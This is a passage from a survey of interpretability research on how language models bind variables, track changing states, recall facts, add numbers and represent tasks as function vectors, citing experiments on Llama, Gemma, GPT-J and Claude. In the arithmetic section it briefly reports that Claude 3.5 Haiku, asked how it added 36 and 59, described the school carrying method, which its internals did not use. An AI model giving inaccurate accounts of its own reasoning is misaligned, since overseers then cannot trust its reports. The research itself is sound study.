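  address    (character 2, object 2)    stored at "coffee"
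  payload    drink 2

answer lookback
  pointer    drink 2                    the payload of the binding lookback
  address    drink 2                    stored at "coffee"
  payload    "coffee"
```

This seems roundabout. Both addresses are stored at "coffee", so one lookback could have fetched the word itself. The best evidence for the detour comes from a swap of this form:

| | Story | Question | Answer |
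|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee. | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee |
| Source | Carla fills a cup with tea. Bob fills a bottle with water. | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | tea |

Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final colon from the source run into the destination run, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contains the drink itself. Copying between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", which was not the answer to either prompt. Carla's drink came first in the source story, so the patched vector apparently carried "the first drink", and the model then looked up the first drink in the destination story.

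The story has only two drinks, so a patch might produce "beer" merely by disrupting "coffee", rather than by pointing the model to the first drink. But disruption alone would be unlikely to do so this consistently, and Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, on stories with three characters and three drinks.

In the filter experiments, position had only a secondary effect. Here it decides the answer, presumably because the meaning of the words can't.

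To test the binding lookback, the researchers reversed the two sentences of the story. In the run where beer came first, they replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" with those from the run where beer came second. This changed each word's labels but not its position. In layers 33 to 38, the swap made the model give the wrong drink, as expected if the addresses at the drinks guide the search.

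Another experiment swapped the labels at the source, on the characters and their containers. With the vectors at the drinks held fixed, the answer flipped in layers 20 to 34. Without that restriction it did not, because the address and the pointer are both copies of the source and changed together. This is the same cancellation that Feng and Steinhardt found when they swapped both sets of labels. Together, the experiments give this order of events:

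| Layers | Place | What the vectors contain |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their order labels |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Copies of those labels, and the drink's own label |
| By 34 | Final token | Pointer to the character and the container |
| 34–52 | Final token | Label of the correct drink |
| 52–56 | Final token | The answer lookback takes place |
| After 56 | Final token | The drink itself |

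Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories built from a handful of templates, and included only cases that the unpatched model answered correctly. Llama-3-70B gets about 95% of these questions right, so the selection excludes few cases, but the results don't show how the model fails. The results came out the same way in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

The lookbacks carried over only partly when the researchers repeated some of the tests on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs. The pointer to the answer appeared at the final token in almost the same layers, 33 to 51, but in substantially different directions of the residual stream. The model seems to follow the same steps in both datasets but write the labels in different formats. A tool that reads pointers in one kind of story might therefore miss them in another.

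### When one character can see another

In the stories so far, Bob had no way of knowing what was in Carla's cup, and the model was instructed to answer "unknown" in such cases. Another version adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so "coffee" becomes the right answer for Bob too. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a visibility lookback, in which the sentence about who sees whom gets its own label, and later tokens use a pointer to that label to fetch information about the observed character.

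The researchers patched in vectors from a story where one character could see the other. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Neither patch alone changed the answer in the layers between, but patching both places together changed it at every layer from 10 onward. The researchers propose that in these middle layers the address is in one place and the pointer is in the other, and the two have to match.

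The gap is weaker evidence for a pointer than the answer "beer" is. A gap would also appear without a pointer if the information moved gradually from the sentence to the question over several layers, since each patch would then replace only part of it.

The payload's content is also uncertain. When the researchers prevented the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the swap succeeded less often, even in layers after the character labels had formed. They infer that the visibility sentence retrieves information about the observed character, probably that character's order label, but they call this speculation. With only two characters, the observed character's label is hard to distinguish from other signals that would have the same effect.

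### The difference from an induction head

Induction heads also retrieve information from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains the name "Carla Gomez" and later "Carla" again. An attention head in an early layer copies information about "Carla" to the next position, so the vector at "Gomez" records that the previous word was "Carla". At the second "Carla", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the probability that "Gomez" comes next.

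The vector at "Gomez" has an address and a payload, as in a lookback, but the pointer is different. An induction head doesn't need a copied label at the second "Carla", because the repeated word already provides something to match. In a lookback, the model copies one reference to two places, which lets it connect words that have nothing in common. For example, the final colon of the prompt matches "coffee" only because both have received "character 2, object 2".

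Prakash and colleagues call this difference fundamental, which may be too strong, since in both cases a later head matches something an earlier head wrote. But the lookback can fetch more kinds of information. For example, the payload of the binding lookback is itself a reference, which the answer lookback then follows.

### Longer lists and competing routes

With two or three pairs, every item is first, last or next to one that is. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that order labels become unreliable in the middle. Models then rely more on two other routes. A swap can separate all three:

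- Destination: Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea. What does Tim love? (tea)
- Source: Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea. What does Ann love? (pie)

| Route | What the patched vector carries | Rough equivalent in code | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | `pairs[2]` | jam |
| Lexical | "The pair with Ann" | `loves["Ann"]` | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | A direct reference to the item | pie |

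In the small model Gemma-2-2B, the positional route almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of a 20-pair list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from pairs close to the one it indicated, so the positional signal was still present but less precise.

The reflexive route makes sense for questions whose answer comes before the word they mention, such as "Who loves tea?". "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text, and attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea for the question to match. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can find through the word "tea" in the question and then follow. For questions in the other direction, the route seems less useful, because a pointer to "pie" seems no more helpful than "pie" itself.

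The swap above can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the finished answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used source lists whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the destination list. A finished answer should still carry over, but a pointer to "cod" would have no match there. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", but when they patched one layer later, it did. The earlier vector must therefore have held a reference rather than the word itself.

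To see how the routes combine, the researchers fitted a formula that gives each pair in the list a score:

```
score of pair i =   w_pos · (bell curve centred on the pair the positional route indicates)
                  + w_lex   if i is the pair the lexical route indicates
                  + w_ref   if i is the pair the reflexive route indicates
```

The bell curve is wider for pairs in the middle of the list, and the weights of the lexical and reflexive routes also depend on where in the list those routes point. For Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by giving every pair the same probability.

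That comparison makes the order labels look worse than they are. When the researchers removed the lexical and reflexive routes but kept the bell curve, the formula still scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question was about. Much of the improvement therefore comes from letting position be approximate. The formula predicts probabilities averaged over 150 swaps at a time, so it describes the model's tendencies better than its answer to any one prompt.

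The same broad pattern appeared in nine models, and it persisted when the researchers inserted filler sentences between the pairs. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical route weakened and the positional signal blurred further, especially in the first half of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

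### When the facts change

Programs constantly change what a variable refers to. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested what models do in a comparable case. A rabbit is in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. The text then says to swap the contents of R and S, and asks what R contains. A program would normally carry out the swap at once, so that the stored record for R now says "sock". The alternative is to leave the old record in place, remember the swap, and apply it when the question arrives:

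```
update at once:       R → sock, S → rabbit, T → toy     then read R
redirect at the end:  R → rabbit, S → sock, T → toy     asked for R, so read S
```

The evidence favours redirection. In Gemma-9B, information about the sock reached the answer directly from where the text first mentioned it, rather than through a revised entry for Box R. Patching the full stop after the swap instruction affected only the box in question, while patching the final colon had a stronger effect for all three boxes. A group of 38 of the 672 attention heads was enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for random groups of that size.

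One set of these heads behaved much like a pointer, in that their attention carried a location rather than the object. When Oh and Demberg redirected the heads' attention from the second box to the first, the logit of the object in the first box rose by 6.79. When they patched in attention from a prompt with different objects but the same boxes and swap, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.26.

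The researchers then moved the binding labels in the heads' queries, in their keys, or in both. If the heads compare a pointer with an address, either change alone should redirect attention, and the two together should cancel out. The table shows how far attention moved towards the wrong label, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no change.

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
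|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Only Gemma-9B clearly passes. Its value of 2.66 means that attention shifted by a factor of about 14, but the most attended label switched in only 47% of cases. Gemma-12B shows the right pattern weakly. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and changing both the query and the keys did not cancel out, so the label seems to matter mainly in the keys. Oh and Demberg interpret this as one strategy with different implementations. It could also mean that their method, which assumes that labels are simple directions, misses the pointer in the Llama queries.

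Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about timing in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using longer texts in which instructions put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token predicted with almost 90% accuracy whether an object was in the queried box, but probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%. The researchers also looked for updated box contents at the instructions and did not find them. The model appears to gather the relevant changes all at once when it reaches the question, without keeping a running record.

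Conversations may work the same way. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 304 cases in which a detail changed partway through a dialogue. It reports that probes could read the old value where the text first gave it (87% to 90% accuracy across models) and the new value where it appeared (89% to 94%). At the point of decision, probes trained to identify which value was current performed close to chance. Nothing here suggests that the new value overwrites the old one, though a failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks information about which is current.

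The instruction to put an object into a box works much like a lookback. Removing an object does not. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the object itself with a tag that makes it less likely as an answer, whichever box it was in. A program would delete one entry from one box, but this method suppresses the word everywhere. The researchers predicted three kinds of error from this and then measured how often the models wrongly left the object out:

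| Text | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of failures of the first two kinds. It helped less with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of the instructions right. These predictions are good evidence for the tag because ordinary tests, which use one object of each type, would not have revealed it.

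### How binding develops in training

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on small programs to study how binding emerges. According to Prakash and colleagues, the ability developed in three phases, from shallow heuristics to a fully systematic mechanism. A model can therefore get some answers right at first without binding anything, and a test that such heuristics can solve would not show when the systematic mechanism has developed.

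Training a model only on programs strongly rewards exact binding, while training on ordinary text may not. Tang and colleagues point to a similar contrast. In earlier research, small models fine-tuned on sequences of rearrangements combined the changes step by step through their layers, but the pretrained models in the box experiments did not. One possible reason is that the box texts name each object outright, so a model can usually copy the answer from an earlier mention without keeping an up-to-date record.

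### How far "pointer" fits

A lookback finds information more like a lookup by key than like a pointer. An attention head has to search the earlier positions for a label that matches the key, "drink 2", whereas a program goes straight to the location that a pointer holds.

Like a pointer, it is indirect. The model can pass a reference along without the information itself, and the same reference fetches different things from different texts, which is why the swap produced "beer". Chen and colleagues' experiment with tables of people, in the first section, showed the same property.

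Researchers also disagree about the form of the labels. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another set of directions that encode bindings and finds that they keep their structure when the text is shuffled. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) multiply the vector for each word by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and add up the products, so that a single vector can hold several word-role pairs without mixing them up. For short sentences, such sums captured more than 60% of the variation in three language models' vectors at the final full stop. If models store whole sentences in this way, they could answer some questions from one position, without pointing back to the original words.

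The pointer analogy fits worst when retrieval goes wrong. A program with a slightly wrong pointer may read unrelated data, and one that follows a pointer to nothing may crash. A model that makes a mistake tends to retrieve a neighbouring item, because similar labels are hard to tell apart. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in a pointer to a word that was not in the list, the model fell back on the positional signal and chose something near the indicated place. "Pointer" is a reasonable name for one of the signals, but the model adds several together to get its answer, so an auditor who read only the pointer could still predict the wrong answer.

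## Do models look answers up or work them out?

A pointer helps only when the information is in the text. The prompt "The capital of Peru is" doesn't contain "Lima", and "36+59=" doesn't contain "95", so a model has to produce both answers from its weights. It could look up a stored answer or build one from parts of the question. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries and wouldn't cover 136+59. A procedure for adding would take less storage and work on sums that never appeared in training.

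Looking the answer up and working it out both give 95, so the evidence for which one the model does has to come from inside the model. That evidence is quite different for facts, sums and situations that change step by step.

### The MLP layer as a memory

The first section mentioned a common reading of MLP layers as memories. Written out, the layer does this to the residual stream x at one position:

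```
H_i    = σ( x · k_i )        how strongly neuron i responds
output = Σ_i  H_i · v_i      what the layer adds to the stream
```

Here k_i is the neuron's input pattern (its key), v_i is its output vector (its value), and σ is a non-linear function. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this reading in 2021. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that Geva's team found keys that matched particular topics or short word sequences, with values that raised the probability of suitable next words.

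A Python dictionary returns the value for the one key that matches exactly, whereas the layer's output blends many values. The formula is matrix multiplication written out one neuron at a time, so it holds for any layer of this design, even one with random weights. Only the claim about what the keys match could be wrong.

Later work by Geva, Kevin Meng and others fitted these memories into an account of how models recall facts. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the MLP layers first add information about the person to the vector at "Jordan". Attention heads at the end of the prompt then extract the relevant attribute, in this case the sport. In programming terms, the name is a key that retrieves a record, and the rest of the prompt selects one field.

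### An attempt to read the entries

In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how the enrichment happens. The team isolated five MLP layers of a pretrained model that convert the two tokens of an athlete's name into a sport (baseball, basketball or American football). These layers alone gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

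The difficulty is that their input is a sum, a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a Michael Duncan may not have. The layers therefore have to respond to the combination, which takes a logical "and". One neuron can compute it:

```
ReLU( is_michael + is_jordan − 1 )        ReLU turns negative numbers into 0
```

The neuron outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. With one such neuron for every athlete, the layers would be a literal lookup table, but they would need a lot of neurons.

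The team tested a cheaper version in which each neuron covers several athletes and each athlete has several neurons. A neuron for both Jordan and Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but such errors would wash out across many neurons. This version makes three predictions, and all of them failed:

- The five layers should work independently, because each neuron reads the name directly. When the team cut the connections between layers, performance dropped significantly.
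- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated, except for two facts that were both years.
- The neurons that pass the sport on to later attention heads should compute the "and" themselves. They accounted for a median of only about 23% of it, so earlier layers had already done much of the work.

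The other hypothesis is that early layers scramble the names and later layers look up the result. The scrambling would work like a hash function in programming, which moves similar keys far apart so that they are easier to store separately. In that case, a probe on the early layers should do no better than chance at identifying the sport, and its accuracy should jump where the lookup starts. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly, though with a noticeable increase between layers 4 and 5. It was already 50% on the raw sum of the two name vectors, where chance is 33%. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. But the early layers did largely break up the additive structure of the names, so the team still considers a weaker form of the hypothesis plausible, though extremely hard to falsify.

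The clearest single component was a neuron in layer 5 that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Disabling it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But some of its effect came from amplifying information already present, and on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

The team thinks it mostly failed at the ambitious version of its goal. Its simple hypotheses were wrong, and it found no replacement that fully explained the layers. The five layers map a name to a sport, as a table would, but nobody has found anything inside them that corresponds to a row.

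### Adding 36 and 59

Sums can be worked out, so it's possible to ask which parts of the process are stored. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the sum 36+59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of more readable units, called features, and maps how these influence each other on a single prompt. (It gave them a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.) For this sum, the map shows two paths that run in parallel:

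```
rough path:   "add something near 57"      →  "near 36 + near 60"      →  "sum is near 92"
exact path:   "add something ending in 9"  →  "ends in 6 + ends in 9"  →  "sum ends in 5"
```

combined:     near 92 and ends in 5      →  95
```

The rough path's estimate doesn't have to be exact. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it. Here the estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85. The method also needs no separate step for carrying the 1.

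The lookup is the middle step of the exact path. Lindsey and colleagues describe "ends in 6 + ends in 9" as an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Such a table needs at most 100 entries to give the last digit of all 10,000 sums. The model combines what it retrieves with an estimate from the other path, so it looks up part of the answer and works out the rest.

The same feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 + ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised the citation.

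A model can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate value. In the prompt `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the features for 4 + 5 raise the probability of "9" by default. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help direct the 9 into the multiplication instead, and the model outputs 27.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They argue that a model learns to describe addition from descriptions in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process.

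### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in four open-weight models, mainly Llama-3-8B, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. Instead, each important neuron follows a simple rule, or heuristic. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. A neuron for results that end in 8 would narrow the candidates to 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons would raise the probability of one of these. Together the neurons raise the probability of the correct number the most, so no single neuron has to identify it.

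About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the middle and late layers to do the arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule, such as a range, a remainder or a pattern of digits. To test whether the rules matter, the researchers disabled the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums where the rule applied, and by less on other sums. It presumably didn't fall further because several other rules apply to the same sum.

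The account also gives a reason for mistakes. When the model got a sum wrong, the neurons gave the correct number less total support than when it got one right, even though slightly more neurons had rules that matched the sum. This is partly because some neurons fail to respond to sums that fit their rule. For example, a neuron for even first numbers might respond to most of them but miss 226.

### Numbers as angles

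Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that the vector for a number contains its position on several circles, plus a component that grows in a straight line:

```
helix(a) = C · [ a,  cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)  for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]
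```

C is a matrix that places these nine numbers in the residual stream. T is the period, the distance after which a circle repeats. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6, 36 and 96 share a position. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock:

```
period 10:    36 → 216°      59 → 324°      sum 540° = 180°   →  ends in 5
period 100:   36 → 129.6°    59 → 212.4°    sum 342°          →  95
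```

When GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, adds two numbers, a few attention heads in layers 9 to 14 copy the numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the vector for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

To test the helix formula, the researchers patched in vectors calculated from it in place of the ones the model had computed. For addition, the calculated vectors raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real vectors and 3.09 for a formula that used powers of the number instead of circles. The helix therefore captures most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses when it adds.

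To add angles, a model has to compute something like cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, which requires multiplying parts of the two vectors. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this intermediate step. Their evidence for the sum's helix was also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models.

### Do the accounts conflict?

| Account | Models | What it describes | How 36 + 59 becomes 95 |
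|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features and the links between them | A table entry gives the last digit and a rough estimate gives the size |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Single neurons | Many simple rules each support a set of numbers that includes 95 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | The form of the vectors | The angles of the two numbers add up |

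These accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron for sums that end in 5 responds to one position on the circle with period 10, so it can be a heuristic in one account and part of a clock in another. The circle with period 100 and the straight line carry roughly the same information as the rough path, and the circles with shorter periods carry the last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar split between size and remainders, but assigns the remainders mainly to attention layers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that its models were fine-tuned on arithmetic, so this difference could come from the models.

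In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the neurons directly to the circles. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer, which fall into separate clusters. Each cluster computes the sum for a circle with a particular period, and each neuron's output lies along the circle that matches its response pattern. Individual neurons follow simple rules, and together the clusters do the addition.

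Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to answer "What month is six months after August?". It adds 6 and 8 to get 14 rather than recalling a stored answer or moving six places around a circle of twelve months. Later layers then turn 14 into February. When the researchers patched the relevant part of the vector from such questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100). It never named a month. The internal state also differed between sums of 3 and 15, though both lead to March. Even when the model got the month wrong, as with twenty months after October, patching produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

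Researchers still disagree about whether the rules amount to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues consider the circles only part of a more complex mechanism, since many of the neurons they studied follow other rules and respond unreliably. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute. The two accounts may differ because they cover different stages of the computation. Clusters in the middle layers could compute the sum, and a more varied set of neurons in the later layers could convert it into a word. GPT-J's change of function around layer 19 would fit this, but nobody seems to have tested whether it explains both sets of results.

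### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Llama-3-8B gets 97% of a set of multiplications right when they appear as Python code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether such gaps arise because the model uses different neurons for each format. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Disabling these shared neurons quickly damaged performance in every format, while disabling random ones had little effect.

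They then looked for arithmetic problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of the multiplication errors. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons fixed almost none.

The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The repair rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the patch may just deliver the finished answer. The patch covers layers 16 and above, the successful run involved the same sum, and in most cases a probe can already read the answer from the last token by layer 19. If the patch does deliver the answer, the repairs would show that later layers read these neurons the same way in every format, but not that the neurons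 compute the answer the same way.

To test the neurons' roles more directly, the researchers labeled them in each format using the classification from Nikankin and colleagues. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher, with the overlap between the labels in two formats averaging 0.75, where 1 means identical, well above chance. A neuron gets a label when its match with a rule passes a fixed threshold, so some mismatches may reflect small changes near the threshold. The neurons seem to keep a similar role across formats, though many do not keep exactly the same rule.

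### Keeping track of a changing state

Sums with two numbers have only one step. Other tasks require a model to apply a long series of changes, such as the swaps in a shell game with cups. Programmers call this kind of operation a scan. It works like a reduce but keeps every intermediate result:

```
reduce(add, [3, 4, 5, 6])  →  18
scan(add, [3, 4, 5, 6])    →  [3, 7, 12, 18]
```

A simple program would go through the list one item at a time. A transformer that applied one change per layer would need 100 layers for 100 changes. But it can save layers if the operation is associative, which means that the grouping doesn't matter: (a·b)·(c·d) gives the same result as ((a·b)·c)·d. Rearrangements have this property. The model can therefore combine neighbouring changes in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on:

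```
position:     0       1         2             3
layer 0:      a       b         c             d
layer 1:      a       a·b       b·c           c·d
layer 2:      a       a·b       a·b·c         a·b·c·d
```

The number of changes covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 changes. Most of the intermediate values represent the combined effect of several changes, not a state of the cups. For example, the entry "c·d" represents what the third and fourth changes do together, whatever order the cups were in before.

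Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and compared their internals with several possible algorithms. In one experiment, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the first part of the sequence at one layer. If a model uses an associative scan, information from the beginning moves further along at each layer, so the length that has to be restored should double each time. It did in some of the models. Probes for the current order of the objects also improved at roughly the expected rate. They found no sign that any model went through the rearrangements one by one.

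The remaining models combined the scan with a shortcut. Any rearrangement is the result of either an even or an odd number of swaps, a property called parity. A model can work out the parity of the final order by counting the odd rearrangements in the sequence, regardless of the order they come in. Three objects have six possible orders, and parity rules out three of them. The scan then determines which of the other three is correct. In these models, probes could read the parity in earlier layers than the full order, and some early attention heads attended to the odd rearrangements. On sequences longer than those in training, the models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the full order right. The models without the shortcut generally did better on longer sequences.

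The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Li and colleagues also got models to use the shortcut by first training them to predict parity.

The researchers stress that each algorithm must produce these patterns, but that other methods could produce them too. The patterns also don't show whether models use a scan for ordinary language, and the box experiments in the previous section suggest that pretrained models often don't use one.

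A model that uses a scan could still use lookups. Three objects have six possible rearrangements, so a table with 6 × 6 = 36 entries covers every way to combine two rearrangements. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of step in a proof about what transformers can compute, where an MLP layer uses partial results to look up a value in a finite table. Knowing how the trained models organise the sequence doesn't tell us how they combine two rearrangements.

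### Program states that a probe can read

Running a program also means updating a state. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text gave five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, followed by the program itself, with commands such as `move` and `turnRight`. The texts never showed the grid partway through a run. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

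The researchers then tested whether a probe could use the model's activations as it wrote each command to tell where the robot would be at that point, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. A simple linear probe scored 63.2% and a more powerful one 82.3%. The probes' accuracy rose as the model got better at writing correct programs.

A powerful probe raises an obvious doubt. The activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to run them. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, for example by making `turnRight` move the robot forward. They recalculated where the robot would have been and trained new probes on the same activations. A probe that runs a list of commands should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The scores were lower:

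| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes were more accurate with the real meanings, so the activations contain more than a list of commands. But the most powerful probe lost only six points even when every command had a new meaning, so it may compute much of the answer itself. The gap in accuracy between real and new meanings is the only evidence here that the information comes from the model. The experiment changed the probe's labels and left the model's activations alone, so it doesn't show that the model uses the robot's position to choose the next command. The programs also had no loops or conditions, which makes their states easier to follow than those of most real code.

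### When "lookup" explains something

Any task with a finite number of inputs can be written as a table. If the key is the whole question and the value is the whole answer, saying that the model looks up 36+59 only restates that it answers 95. A lookup description is more informative when the key uses only part of the question, because it then predicts which inputs will behave alike. For example, an entry for "ends in 6 + ends in 9" should affect 36+59, 46+29 and the year of a journal article, but only the last digit of each result. Replacing the entry tests this prediction. The test could have failed, but the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

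Llama-3.1-8B computes 14 as an intermediate step in finding the month six months after August. It would not need to compute 14 if it had the answer stored, so this is good evidence against a direct lookup of the month. The step from 14 to February could still be a lookup.

Facts are different because a model can't work out which sport an athlete plays from the name alone. Michael Jordan's sport has to be stored in the weights somehow, so calling recall a lookup is safe but explains little. It would explain more if researchers could identify what serves as the key, which neurons hold an entry, and whether changing one athlete's entry leaves the others unchanged. *Fact Finding* tested specific hypotheses about the key and the neurons, and found the simplest ones false.

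Failure on unfamiliar inputs doesn't always mean that a model is looking answers up. A lookup table fails on inputs it doesn't cover, but a procedure can also fail when an input is too long. The models that tracked rearrangements were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length of those in training and much worse on longer ones. This was true even of the models whose internals looked most like a scan.

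## Do models store functions that can be applied to new inputs?

Unlike a lookup table, a function can take new inputs. Programs can also treat a function as a value, which means they can store it under a name, pass it around and apply it later. This takes three separate abilities:

```
select:    f = plural
execute:   f("peach")                   →  "peaches"
map:       map(f, [bus, peach, pen])    →  [buses, peaches, pens]
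```

A model could contain a signal that selects the plural while other parts form it, just as the name `plural` in a program identifies a function but doesn't contain its code. There is good evidence that models can select functions this way, less evidence about which parts execute them, and very little that models map them over lists.

### A function as a vector

People often specify a function by giving examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) investigates where a model represents the task that the examples demonstrate.

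They ran GPT-J on many such prompts and recorded the average output of each attention head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated a task, and patched in the average output of one head at a time. A head scores well if the patch makes the right answer more likely. The ten best of GPT-J's 448 heads, averaged over many tasks, supply the function vector:

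```
ā(t)  = average output of head a at the last token, over prompts that demonstrate task t
score = P(right answer on a shuffled prompt with ā(t) patched in) − P(right answer without the patch)
v(t)  = sum of ā(t) over the ten heads with the highest average score

new prompt:   h(last token) + v(t)     in layer 9 of 28
```

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities. It includes only words that the model handled correctly when it had ten proper examples.

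| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

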